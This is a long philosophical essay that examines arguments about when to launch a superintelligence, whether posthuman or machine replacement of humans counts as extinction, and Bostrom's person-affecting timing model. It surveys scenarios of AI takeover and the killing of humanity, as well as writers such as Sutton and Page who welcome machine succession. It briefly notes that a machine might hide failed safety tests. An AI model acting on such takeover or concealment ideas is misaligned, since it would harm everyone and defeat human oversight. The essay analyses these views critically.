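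The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, summarises Walker's reasoning as a choice among three options. If people carry on as they are, more and more will gain the means to do terrible harm, particularly through biotechnology. Giving up the dangerous knowledge and tools would require draconian measures. The third option is to create posthumans, which Walker thought would add little danger because humans can already destroy civilisation, or soon will be able to. He also thought posthumans, being smarter and more virtuous, would be the best leaders through such a period.

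The New Atlantis replies that this is close to a tautology: if the project produces wise and virtuous beings, they will behave wisely and virtuously. It also asks why posthuman virtue should look like virtue to humans. Walker can answer the first point by saying that he is comparing gambles and that even an uncertain chance of better leaders is worth having. But he would then need some idea of how likely the project is to produce beings who are clever but not virtuous.

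Torres (2009), in *Rational Capitulationism*, reached the same recommendation by ruling out alternatives. Torres was pessimistic about technology and thought its dangers might multiply exponentially along with its benefits, but found it "entirely implausible" that people would give up a whole field or stop all attempts to re-engineer human beings. The argument omits the option of a temporary delay, which would be easier to achieve than giving up the technology for good.

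The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same danger. They argued that enhancing human intelligence with drugs or genetic engineering would speed up science and so give a morally corrupt minority new ways to cause great harm. They therefore wanted moral enhancement, which would make people behave better, to come first. If moral enhancement is still a long way off, they argued, that is at least one reason to oppose further cognitive enhancement.

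Their argument doesn't require posthumans to be worse than humans. If one in ten million people with the ability to destroy civilisation would do it in a given year, the risk is 0.01 per cent a year with a thousand such people and about 63 per cent with ten million. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people have that ability, even if Walker is right that nobody can do worse than destroy civilisation.

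Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, replies that the accelerated science Persson and Savulescu feared might also make large moral improvements possible. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, discuss the bioethicist John Harris's objection that the proposal seems to support delaying cognitive progress that would save lives. They argue that it would also threaten progress on moral enhancement. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) questions whether the two kinds of enhancement are separable, since enhancing someone's mind partly requires promoting certain moral goods.

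Fenton has a good point about what science could eventually achieve, but the order of developments still matters. One laboratory might be enough to make a new virus, while moral enhancement would have to reach almost everyone, including people who don't want it. If it made 99 per cent of those ten million people harmless, the remaining 100,000 would still pose a risk of about 1 per cent a year. This is also a problem for Persson and Savulescu's remedy.

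Persson and Savulescu wrote about enhanced people, but a machine that anyone could use would raise the same problem, because it would enable more people to cause a catastrophe, though it wouldn't make any of them cleverer.

### Whether it would end background risk

Bostrom still holds a version of the second premise. In 2026 he wrote that an aligned superintelligence, one whose goals match what people intend, could help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. He also argued that forgoing superintelligence carries risks. But the timing model requires the much stronger premise that a successful launch ends background risk altogether.

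Nielsen argues that superintelligence would speed up the discovery of threats as well as benefits. He thinks any sufficiently deep understanding of nature can lead to both. Learning how a virus evades the immune system, for example, helps people design both gene therapies and weapons. Researchers may also find dangers they were not looking for. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb they expected to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. A superintelligence might make such discoveries ten or a hundred times faster.

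Defences would not necessarily speed up as much, because many of them depend on institutions. Suppose a dangerous nanobot is ten years away, while a defence would take twelve years to design and three more to build around the world, leaving the world vulnerable for five years. If a superintelligence makes research ten times faster but construction takes as long as before, the nanobot arrives after one year and the defence after 4.2. The period of vulnerability gets shorter, as Bostrom says, but it still lasts 3.2 years and begins nine years sooner. If faster research also uncovers several other weapons, the total danger could increase.

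Nielsen doesn't think aligning the machine would solve this problem. He compares alignment to trying to prevent fires by making matches safe. Societies control fire mainly through building materials, inspections and fire services, and the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014. He also cites researchers who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model so that it gave far more help with obtaining pandemic viruses.

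The comparison with matches leaves out the most important feature of a superintelligence, which is that an aligned one could withhold a dangerous discovery, design a defence before anyone else found the threat, and help institutions act faster. The retraining experiment also used a model that anyone could download, whereas a company could keep a superintelligence on its own computers. Nielsen answers that armies and other companies would build versions without the safeguards.

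The second premise therefore depends largely on whether the first superintelligence could stop people from building or misusing others. If it could, it would be close to the singleton that Bostrom hoped might prevent an evolutionary whimper, and it could remove most of the background risk that comes from human activity. But whoever controlled it could also impose their values on everyone, which Bostrom classes as a shriek. That danger is part of the transition risk, so the superintelligence most able to reduce background risk may also be among the most dangerous to launch.

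If superintelligence spread to many owners, defences would have to work against every kind of weapon those owners could make. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about this because some future technologies may be much easier to use as weapons than to defend against. It suggests that surveillance could prevent some of the harm. Nielsen agrees that surveillance has been important to safety in many fields, but warns that it gives power to the people doing the watching. He hopes for technical methods that limit this power, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA while the orders remain encrypted.

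Nielsen also doubts that companies will pay for enough protection. Airlines have a strong reason to prevent crashes, and deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. A company has much less reason to protect the world from a weapon that somebody else might develop years later using knowledge from its product. He therefore expects that civilisation will have to solve the safety problem repeatedly, and thinks posthumans would face it with their own successors.

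The timing model can include some of this danger. Suppose a successful launch brought a one-off risk from the discoveries it made possible. If waiting did not reduce this risk, the best launch date would stay the same, because the risk would lower the chance of survival by the same proportion whatever the launch date. But if people could use the wait to prepare for those discoveries, the risk would be another reason to delay. If it raised the total initial risk in the first row from 10 to 20 per cent, and the total still fell by 2 per cent a year, the best wait would increase from 37 to about 72 years.

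## The argument that replacement by posthumans is not extinction

The timing model counts a launch as a success if humanity survives it, but doesn't specify who counts as humanity. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and doesn't mention *Homo sapiens*. Under this definition, our species could disappear without an existential disaster if the posthumans or machines that replaced it achieved everything humanity might have achieved.

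*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) describes two ways the human species could become extinct. It could turn into one or more new forms of life, different enough that they no longer count as *Homo sapiens*, or it could die out without any meaningful replacement. Bostrom's discussion of extinction risks covers only dying out, and he deals with transformation separately. He also restates the definition of an existential disaster as something that cuts off the potential for "future desirable development". Under this definition, successors have to be worth having, but people who accept it can still disagree completely about which successors qualify.

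### Good and bad extinction

In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Émile Torres (2015, then writing as Phil Torres) argued against the common use of "existential risk" for anything that might end our species. In Torres's thought experiment, natural selection over millions of years turns humans into a new species, *Gedanken experimentus*, that is more intelligent, wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we are. It can build technologies capable of destroying the universe, and has worked out how to ensure nobody ever uses them.

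If posthumans replaced *Homo sapiens*, anyone who equates existential risk with the end of our species would have to call the change a catastrophe. Torres named this the Problem of Good Extinction. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem because intelligent life from Earth would have survived and improved.

But his definition runs into the opposite problem. Suppose researchers upload a religious extremist, the upload copies itself, and the copies make themselves superintelligent. They keep his beliefs, kill everyone else, colonise the cosmos and flourish. By the definition, this is not an existential disaster, because intelligent life from Earth has neither died out nor lost its potential, at least if "potential" means technological progress and growth. Torres called this the Problem of Bad Extinction, and remarked that if it weren't a problem, there would be no point in trying to make AI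 friendly. That is somewhat overstated, since a hostile AI might also waste the future, but the case shows that the definition leaves out something most people care about.

Torres tentatively proposed a third definition, under which the disaster must befall either the current population or a future population "that we care about". This gives the expected answer in both cases, but the answer can change depending on who "we" are. Torres counts the extremist's takeover as an existential disaster because we don't want superintelligent posthumans to destroy our lineage. Someone who did want that could use the same definition and reach the opposite conclusion.

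Torres also asked whether intelligent life would have survived if a volcanic winter killed every human but spared the chimpanzees. Bostrom's later definition of "intelligent", which requires the capacity for science and cumulative culture, excludes chimpanzees as they are now. But their descendants might qualify after some millions of years, and they too would have originated on Earth. Read literally, Bostrom's wording doesn't require successors to have any connection with human beings.

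### What successors would need

Writers who welcome some kind of succession usually require more than that the successors come from Earth. Some require that the successors descend from us, that individual people survive, that human values are preserved, or that the successors are conscious, while others require only intelligence.

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his argument mostly on the idea that robots would be our descendants. *Mind Children* (1988) describes a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec*. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents.

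The comforting comparison with children doesn't match what Moravec expected. He thought machines developing freely in space would eventually want the Earth for their own purposes. In another of the extracts from Elon University, he doubts that humanity would last long after that, and predicts that the takeover will be "swift and painless". Children normally outlive their parents without killing them. The takeover Moravec describes would still be killing, even though the machines would have human ancestors and might remember them with interest.

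Moravec still thought people should guide the transition. Elon University's *Superhumanism* quotes him as saying that everything depends on how people create the machines, and that designing them and the corporate laws that control them would be humanity's most important task. If people did this well, he expected a period of comfort and plenty before the machines took over.

Moravec also said that "we can change ourselves", which would meet a stricter condition, that the people alive today should survive as individuals. Gradual enhancement meets this condition if each change preserves the person. Uploading meets it only if copying the pattern of someone's mind preserves that person, as Moravec argued in *Mind Children*. In his essay for IEET, Fuller complains that Bostrom neglects the possibility that human and machine identities will merge. If enough people merged with machines, it would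 be hard to say whether one group had replaced the other.

Yudkowsky cares more about the successors' values than their ancestry. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres's hostile review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, quotes his public conversations. In one, he told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he was not worried about a better organism replacing him, but that "the organism won't be better". In another, he said he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to create godlike minds that cared about each other, were aware of the world and had fun. He added that people do not actually face this choice.

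Yudkowsky's condition includes consciousness, which is the main condition for Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind effective accelerationism. In 2022 Verdon said that the consciousness his movement wanted to preserve didn't have to be human, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. The philosopher Derek Shiller looks at how well the successors would live. He argues that if humans could make artificial creatures with better lives than humans have, they should engineer their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to those creatures. Bostrom also requires more than intelligence, since he counts a rich civilisation of unconscious machines as a flawed realisation of humanity's potential.

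Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, came close to treating intelligence as enough. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that billions would die in a war between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines called artilects, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. De Garis sided with the Cosmists, though with misgivings. He accepted that the machines might exterminate humanity but thought building them could still be worth the risk.

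More recent advocates often argue that succession is inevitable. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (a method that trains AI systems through rewards), says machines may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a prominent AI researcher, takes comfort in being a small part of the universe's progress towards greater complexity. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and accused an opponent of "speciesism" (prejudice in favour of one's own species). Torres quotes all three in Truthdig.

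Inevitability is a poor reason to welcome something, since everyone's death is inevitable too. The charge of speciesism is more serious. It would be hard to justify killing a conscious machine merely because it runs on silicon. But that argument supports giving machines and people equal protection, so it can't justify letting machines kill people.

### Four cases

If parents chose freely to enhance their children, the original species could disappear without anyone being killed. Suppose that one in ten children of unenhanced parents is enhanced, that enhanced people have only enhanced children, and that family sizes are the same in both groups. After 44 generations, or about 1,100 years, fewer than 1 per cent of people would be unenhanced.

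Universal uploading is harder to judge. If an upload is the same person as the original, everyone has survived in a new form. If it is only a duplicate, everyone has died, even though they all agreed to the procedure. Asking the uploads wouldn't settle the matter, because in either case each would remember its human life and report that it had survived.

In the remaining cases, humans do not consent to being replaced. Conscious machines might displace them and then live well. Or an optimiser without consciousness, such as Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator, might kill everyone and leave nobody to enjoy the result.

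The table below shows which writers would probably call each outcome a disaster. Most answers are inferences from the conditions above, since the writers did not all discuss the same four cases.

| Writer | Voluntary enhancement | Universal uploading | Conscious machines displace unwilling humans | Unconscious optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | No | No | No | Unclear |
| De Garis | No | No | A terrible cost, but perhaps worth paying | Unclear |
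| Sutton | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Verdon | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Bostrom | No | No, if the uploads are conscious | Not existential by his definition if the future goes well, though he lists machine takeover as a bang | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | No | No | Yes, unless there were no other way to get good successors | Yes |
| Torres, since 2023 | Probably, if it replaced the species within a few millennia | Probably | Yes | Yes |

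Moravec's answer to the last case is unclear because he seems to have assumed that capable machines would have minds. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he wrote that many tools were already beginning to have minds, and he expected that within the next half century robots would learn as mammals do. If capable machines would not have minds, he would lose most of his reason for calling the robots our children.

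The writers disagree most about machines that are conscious, flourishing and unwelcome. Many familiar stories of AI takeover don't specify whether the machine is conscious, so readers can't tell which of the last two columns applies.

### Whether warnings of extinction mislead the public

Since 2023, Torres has argued that transhumanists use extinction terms in two senses. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* distinguishes a colloquial sense of "existential risk" (the death of every human being) from the technical sense (the loss of humanity's long-term potential). Torres thinks people should care about the first and reject the second, because that potential is a future full of digital posthumans that most people never asked for.

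The difference could affect how much harm someone would accept. Asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities), Yudkowsky answered that enough people should survive to form a viable population with a sustainable food supply, which would leave "a chance of reaching the stars someday". Torres cites a study estimating that 3 billion people would survive a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Such a war would kill about 5 billion people and might still not be an existential disaster in the technical sense.

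The following year Torres extended the criticism to the word "humanity". Most people use it to mean *Homo sapiens*, but transhumanists and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, often include posthuman descendants, as Bostrom does. Toby Ord, for example, warns against extinction but also writes in *The Precipice* that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy".

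Effective accelerationists' language is more clearly inconsistent. In one issue of their newsletter, they said that they loved humans and did not want to get rid of them. In another, they said that their ideology was not "human-centric" and that any flourishing consciousness was good. Torres suggests that the friendlier statement might just be marketing. Elon Musk described a battle between "extinctionists" and "humanists" and seemed to count himself among the humanists. Torres replies in Truthdig that Musk's company Neuralink aims to merge brains with AI, so Musk objects to what might replace us rather than to replacement itself.

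Torres's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book adds another distinction, between "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, whether or not it has successors, and "final extinction", in which it dies out and leaves none. Torres claims that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction and hide this from their readers. The review also contrasts the book's claim that humanity could decide not to build superintelligence with a footnote in a 2024 report from their institute, which said that never building it "would be tragic".

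Readers who thought the authors wanted a permanent ban would be mistaken, but the authors don't seem to have been hiding their view, which appears in a footnote in a public report and in a series of public conversations. Someone who would give up a leg to save a child may still care about walking, and Yudkowsky's willingness to sacrifice humanity if nothing else would work likewise doesn't show that he is indifferent to it.

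Torres relies heavily on a remark by Yudkowsky about clearing all the humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park. The remark is ambiguous in context. Just before it, Yudkowsky sees a case for letting people who already exist choose eternal youth without enhancing their brains, so he may have meant moving people elsewhere rather than getting rid of them. He also asks whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once transhuman children were possible. That question is better evidence for Torres's view that Yudkowsky doesn't expect the species to continue for long.

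Transhumanists are not alone in using "humanity" ambiguously. Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word in many ways and don't seem to agree on what it means.

If the machine kills everyone and leaves nothing of value, that is extinction in either sense, so the warning is the same. In a survey that Torres cites, 55 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Yudkowsky fears the same event. The public could still be misled about what the people giving the warning want to happen afterwards, which matters when they propose a policy. Torres and Yudkowsky both want to stop the development of superintelligence now, but only Torres wants the ban to be permanent, partly because nobody could guarantee control over a system that keeps rewriting itself.

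### Going extinct and being extinct

Whether the disappearance of our species would be bad is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on whether someone means the process or the result. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, which is like the difference between dying and being dead. Torres has also sorted the main positions on whether extinction would be bad into three groups and applied them to extinction caused by superintelligence.

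On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. If a superintelligence killed everyone violently, the suffering and early deaths would make this the worst catastrophe possible. Knowing that everything was ending might also cause a kind of despair that smaller disasters don't. But suppose the superintelligence used good philosophical arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the species died out over 120 years. If nobody suffered or died early, an equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in this. Painless, instantaneous death is a harder case, because philosophers disagree about whether death harms the person who dies.

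On a further-loss view, extinction is also bad because of what the world would lack, which might be future happiness, art and science, or the only beings capable of moral choice. Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people might live over the next 10 million years if the population stayed constant and lives lasted a century. That is more than 60,000 lives for each of the 8 billion people a takeover might kill, so someone who counts them all will think that being extinct is much worse than going extinct. On this view, even the peaceful extinction by persuasion would be a tragedy.

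The possibility of posthuman successors complicates the further-loss view. If a superintelligence killed everyone but had a valuable life, or created other beings who did, the future might still contain much of the happiness that would otherwise have been lost. Someone who cared only about total happiness would have to weigh this against the 8 billion deaths, and might decide that the takeover was good overall. The loss would still be enormous to someone who cared about specifically human art or friendship.

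Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Their reasons include human suffering and the damage people do to other living things. Most of them reject murder as a means of extinction. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and accepts only the latter, in which people stop having children. Most pro-extinctionists would therefore welcome the persuasive superintelligence and condemn the violent one, though they would think the world better off once the killing was over.

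Torres also applies the term "pro-extinctionist" to people who want machines to replace us. The term is accurate if it refers to our species, but Benatar wants less suffering and nobody to take our place, while Page wants almost the opposite, a galaxy full of digital minds.

Torres mostly holds an equivalence view, which is hard to reconcile with opposing all replacement. If everyone freely chose enhancement and nobody suffered or died early, an equivalence theorist would have no objection to the end of *Homo sapiens*. Torres also has some sympathy with further-loss views, including one they call humanism, which could supply an objection. But Torres would then have to explain what is lost when people choose to have healthier and cleverer descendants.

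### Change and killing

Defenders of posthumanity can use *Gedanken experimentus* against Torres's later position, since benign evolution would count as a catastrophe under a definition that requires one species to last forever. Torres partly allowed for this in 2024 by describing the real humanists as people who oppose any posthuman replacing or marginalising our species "within the next few centuries or millennia", which does not rule out slow natural change.

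It isn't obvious why speed should matter so much. The voluntary enhancement in the example takes about 1,100 years, which is fast enough for Torres to object, although it involves no more killing than evolution does. A slower change would give people longer to notice and reverse mistakes. That is a good reason for caution, but it applies equally to a rapid change that left everyone a member of *Homo sapiens*.

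Consent and continuity seem to explain more. Nobody is killed when people choose to change and remain themselves, or when they have children who differ from them and outlive them in the usual way. But if machines take over against people's will, people are killed, however admirable the machines are. By this standard, *Gedanken experimentus* is acceptable and the extremist's uploads are not, without any appeal to species. Moravec's swift takeover is also unacceptable, even though he compares the machines to children.

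Consent is a difficult test to apply, however. Children can't agree in advance to their own enhancement, and a parent who wanted an ordinary child might feel unable to have one if every other child were much cleverer. The summary of a July 2026 article by Torres on The Nation's *Émile Torres* page warns that many people are "growing inured" to the push to digitise everything, including humanity. People can accept every step of a change voluntarily and still end up with a result they would not have chosen. But parents already make lasting decisions for their children, so these problems are a stronger reason to keep the unenhanced option open than to forbid enhancement.

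Bostrom's definition of existential disaster depends on whether the future keeps its value, not on whether people consent. Killing 8 billion unwilling people would be mass murder either way. Someone can believe this and still accept the definition, but they would have to reject Bostrom's rule that any outcome that avoids existential disaster is "okay".

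## The argument that delay costs the lives of people now alive

Bostrom's rule about "okay" outcomes does not depend on when they happen. If humanity avoided every existential disaster and became posthuman in two hundred years, the outcome would count as okay, even though everyone now alive would have died long before. This is a large omission, because many transhumanists hoped to see the posthuman world themselves. Bostrom raised the problem briefly in 2002 and devoted a paper to it in 2026.

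### The eighty-year aside and maxipok

In an aside at the end of the 2002 paper's list of shrieks, Bostrom writes that one could argue a desirable posthuman world would contain as many as possible of the people alive now, since many of them very much want to go on living and become posthuman. On this view, a transition that came after nearly all of them had died would be a shriek. Without a breakthrough in life extension or widespread use of cryonics, even a smooth transition eighty years away would be "a major existential risk".

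Bostrom didn't say he accepted this. It follows only if "desirable" means desirable for the people now alive, and he left that question open. It would also have the strange consequence that every earlier generation could have claimed to be the victim of an existential disaster, because each died before any such transition.

A year later, in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view and reached a very different conclusion. He later summarised it as the claim that, on this view, even very long delays in technology can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. This is because the future could be so large. Suppose a civilisation could flourish for a billion years and each year is worth the same. A delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of the total value, so it is worth accepting for a one-percentage-point higher chance of survival.

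Bostrom's "maxipok" rule (maximise the probability of an okay outcome) reflects the same priority. He argued that an existential disaster would be so bad that avoiding one should usually outweigh other concerns when people act for humankind as a whole.

Suppose one plan gives a 90 per cent chance of a good transition in ten years, and another gives a 91 per cent chance in a hundred years. Under maxipok, the second plan is better, although almost nobody now alive would benefit from it. But if "desirable" means desirable for people now alive, as in the aside, the second plan leads to a shriek even if the transition goes well, so the first plan is better. How much delay is acceptable under maxipok therefore depends on whose interests count.

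### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as simulations, aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

Bostrom compares AI development to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette some critics have suggested. The patient might die on the operating table, but without the operation the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack keeps adding up. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally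 say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

The paper starts with a simple choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Bostrom estimates that the average person has about 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, he assumes, people would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant rate they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when:

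(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The general version uses four quantities. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before a launch and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful one. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant yearly risk *m*, a person can expect 1/*m* more years, so never launching gives *q*₀/*m*₀ quality-adjusted years and launching now gives (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching gives more when:

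*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and equal quality of life before and after the launch, the threshold is again 97 per cent. If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6 per cent.

The threshold is so high mainly because the calculation uses a life expectancy of 1,400 years after a launch. If people could expect only 60 years, perhaps because ageing turned out to be hard to cure, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. Discounting future years also lowers the threshold considerably. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 40 expected years count as about 18 and 1,400 as only about 33, which puts the threshold at 44 per cent.

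Bostrom claims that developing superintelligence reasonably soon raises life expectancy even under highly pessimistic assumptions about the risk. He says this "becomes clear" in the PDF, but only that it "becomes plausible" in the version posted on LessWrong. The weaker wording seems right, since the claim depends on people living for a very long time after superintelligence is launched and caring about the later centuries of their lives.

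### How the best date changes

People can also wait while researchers make the machine safer. In Bostrom's model, with *k* again as the rate of safety progress, the best moment to launch comes when transition risk has fallen to:

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*)

This threshold is almost the same as the one for maximising humanity's chance of survival, but it uses the yearly risk that an individual dies instead of the yearly risk that humanity does. The individual risk is 2.5 per cent, whereas the illustrations for humanity mostly used 0.1 per cent. With a transition risk of 50 per cent that falls by 2 per cent a year, the best wait for humanity was 118 years, but people now alive should launch at once because the risk is already below their threshold of 54 per cent. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) had already noted that selfish actors who value their own survival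 should accept riskier gambles than humanity should.

In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best wait before launch is longest when safety improves at a moderate speed. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch immediately, because people would die faster than the machine became safer. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it falls by 50 per cent a year, the best wait is 3.9 years, because most of the safety work is soon done.

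Bostrom then adds further considerations one at a time. These are the best waits when safety work reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year:

| Version of the model | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Adding life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
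| Adding diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting the future favours a longer wait before the launch, because most of the benefits are centuries away while the risk of dying in the launch is immediate. Better life after the launch favours a shorter wait. If that life is good enough, discounting instead favours launching sooner, because impatient people want the improvement soon.

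Even the prospect of an infinitely good life wouldn't always justify an immediate launch, because people who want such a life also want to survive to enjoy it. Given the discount rate and safety progress in the table, waiting would still be better whenever the risk was above about 34 per cent.

With diminishing returns, ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. In the earlier versions, 1,400 years are 35 times as valuable as 40. The degree of risk aversion that Bostrom takes from health economics would reduce that to about 14 times, which is still a very large gain.

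### Priority for the worse off

The best date also varies from person to person. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to anyone's life without changing its quality. Someone with 10 years left could accept a risk of up to 67 per cent and still gain on average, while someone with 60 years left could accept only 25 per cent. Poor, ill and unhappy people also have less to lose and more to gain from a better life.

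Many theories of social welfare give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Bostrom argues that this would bring the best date forward, since people who are old or sick can't wait for better odds. He thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so he doesn't accept the objection that their youth might make them prefer to wait.

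The result would reverse under what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is unfortunate but living much longer adds little. The young would then be the ones at risk of missing out, and the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view because old age now tends to bring illness, loneliness and dependence, which a superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value life, but it is little guide to the value of a ninth or tenth century of life.

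### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate and that people could launch a superintelligence today. Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time before the technology exists from any pause between having it and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the actual system and use its help.

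In his scenarios, risk first falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year, then 25 per cent, then 5 or 10 per cent, and finally 2 per cent. If the first stage lasted four months and the second a year, they would cut the risk roughly in half. Halving it again at 5 per cent a year would take more than thirteen years. The best pause in these scenarios is therefore often a few months or years. It can even make sense to hurry beforehand, so that the period of rapid safety progress begins sooner.

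Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and be prepared to slow down before full deployment. The length of the pause should also depend on evidence. In one version of the model, the initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. The system then takes a test that it fails with a probability equal to its actual risk at the time.

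By the time of the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk from 50 to 40 per cent. Passing would lower the estimate to about 24 per cent and failing would raise it to about 64, so repeated passes favour launching early and repeated failures favour waiting. This is sensible, but the model assumes that the machine can't hide its failures.

Better medicine would also favour waiting. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, waiting fifty years might do them no more harm than waiting ten does now. But Bostrom thinks the world is more likely to become deadlier around the time the technology arrives, for example because weaker AI systems help people make biological weapons, and that would favour a shorter pause.

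He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later ones, move the work to secret military projects, or let hardware accumulate until progress resumes explosively. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead, because such a pause would end when a competitor caught up. But he admits the current lead is only a few months, so this kind of pause might be too short to provide much safety.

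### Future people

Several critics think the paper starts from the wrong assumptions. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the paper leaves out future generations, which Bostrom had done much to make philosophers take seriously. Bostrom says openly that he is considering only existing people, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom say he was only working out what one view implies, while readers come away with a case for building superintelligence quickly.

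Commenters on LessWrong raised the same objection, and some called the person-affecting view sociopathic. The label seems unfair, because the view gives equal weight to everyone alive, and people can hold it for altruistic reasons. It isn't obvious that creating more happy people helps anyone. But existing people often care about what happens after their deaths, and the calculation mostly leaves out those wishes too.

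Bostrom replied on the forum that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible mixture of views, so its implications are worth working out. He has also written papers from the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments make decisions. Governments spend much more on their present citizens than on distant generations. This shows that they give future people less weight, but a commenter pointed out that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

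A small amount of concern for the future can greatly lengthen the best wait. In the simplest timing model, with an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, people should wait 9.4 years and launch when the risk is 19 per cent. Suppose they also value the combined survival of all future generations as much as another 1,400 years of life for everyone now alive. If humanity is certain to survive the wait, they should then wait 17 years, until the risk is 8 per cent. If they value the future ten times as much, they should wait about 39 years, until the risk is below 1 per cent. Someone who counted every possible future life equally would give the future far more weight than either example does.

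Häggström worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage powerful people who already want to move fast, such as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He has a point. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, yet he also offers a slogan as its possible practical upshot. In his introduction to the LessWrong version, Bostrom says that the planned impersonal analysis "might never get done".

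### Consent

Häggström complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, even though a launch would put everyone's life at risk. A surgeon, by comparison, would normally ask the patient before operating. Requiring everybody to agree would amount to a ban, which Häggström thinks may be too much to ask, so he proposes requiring the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population first.

Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would take the gamble. He thinks most would reject the question if asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but it is a reasonable guess, since few people give very long life much priority. He considers it paternalistic to answer that they misunderstand their own interests, and he objects to imposing a 95 per cent risk of death on people for their own good.

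Bostrom thinks people's concerns for their relatives may roughly cancel out, because an old person might prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild while a young person might prefer haste for the sake of a grandparent. But people can also want the world to continue, or to remain one they understand, and neither wish has an obvious opposite to cancel it.

Majority consent would not fully solve the problem, because almost half of humanity could still face a risk they had rejected. Refusal would also leave some people who wanted the treatment to die without it. Still, allowing people to die of a disease that nobody can yet cure is different from killing them in an attempt to cure it. The heart patient risks only their own life, and their children will survive if the operation fails.

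### A few long lives against many deaths

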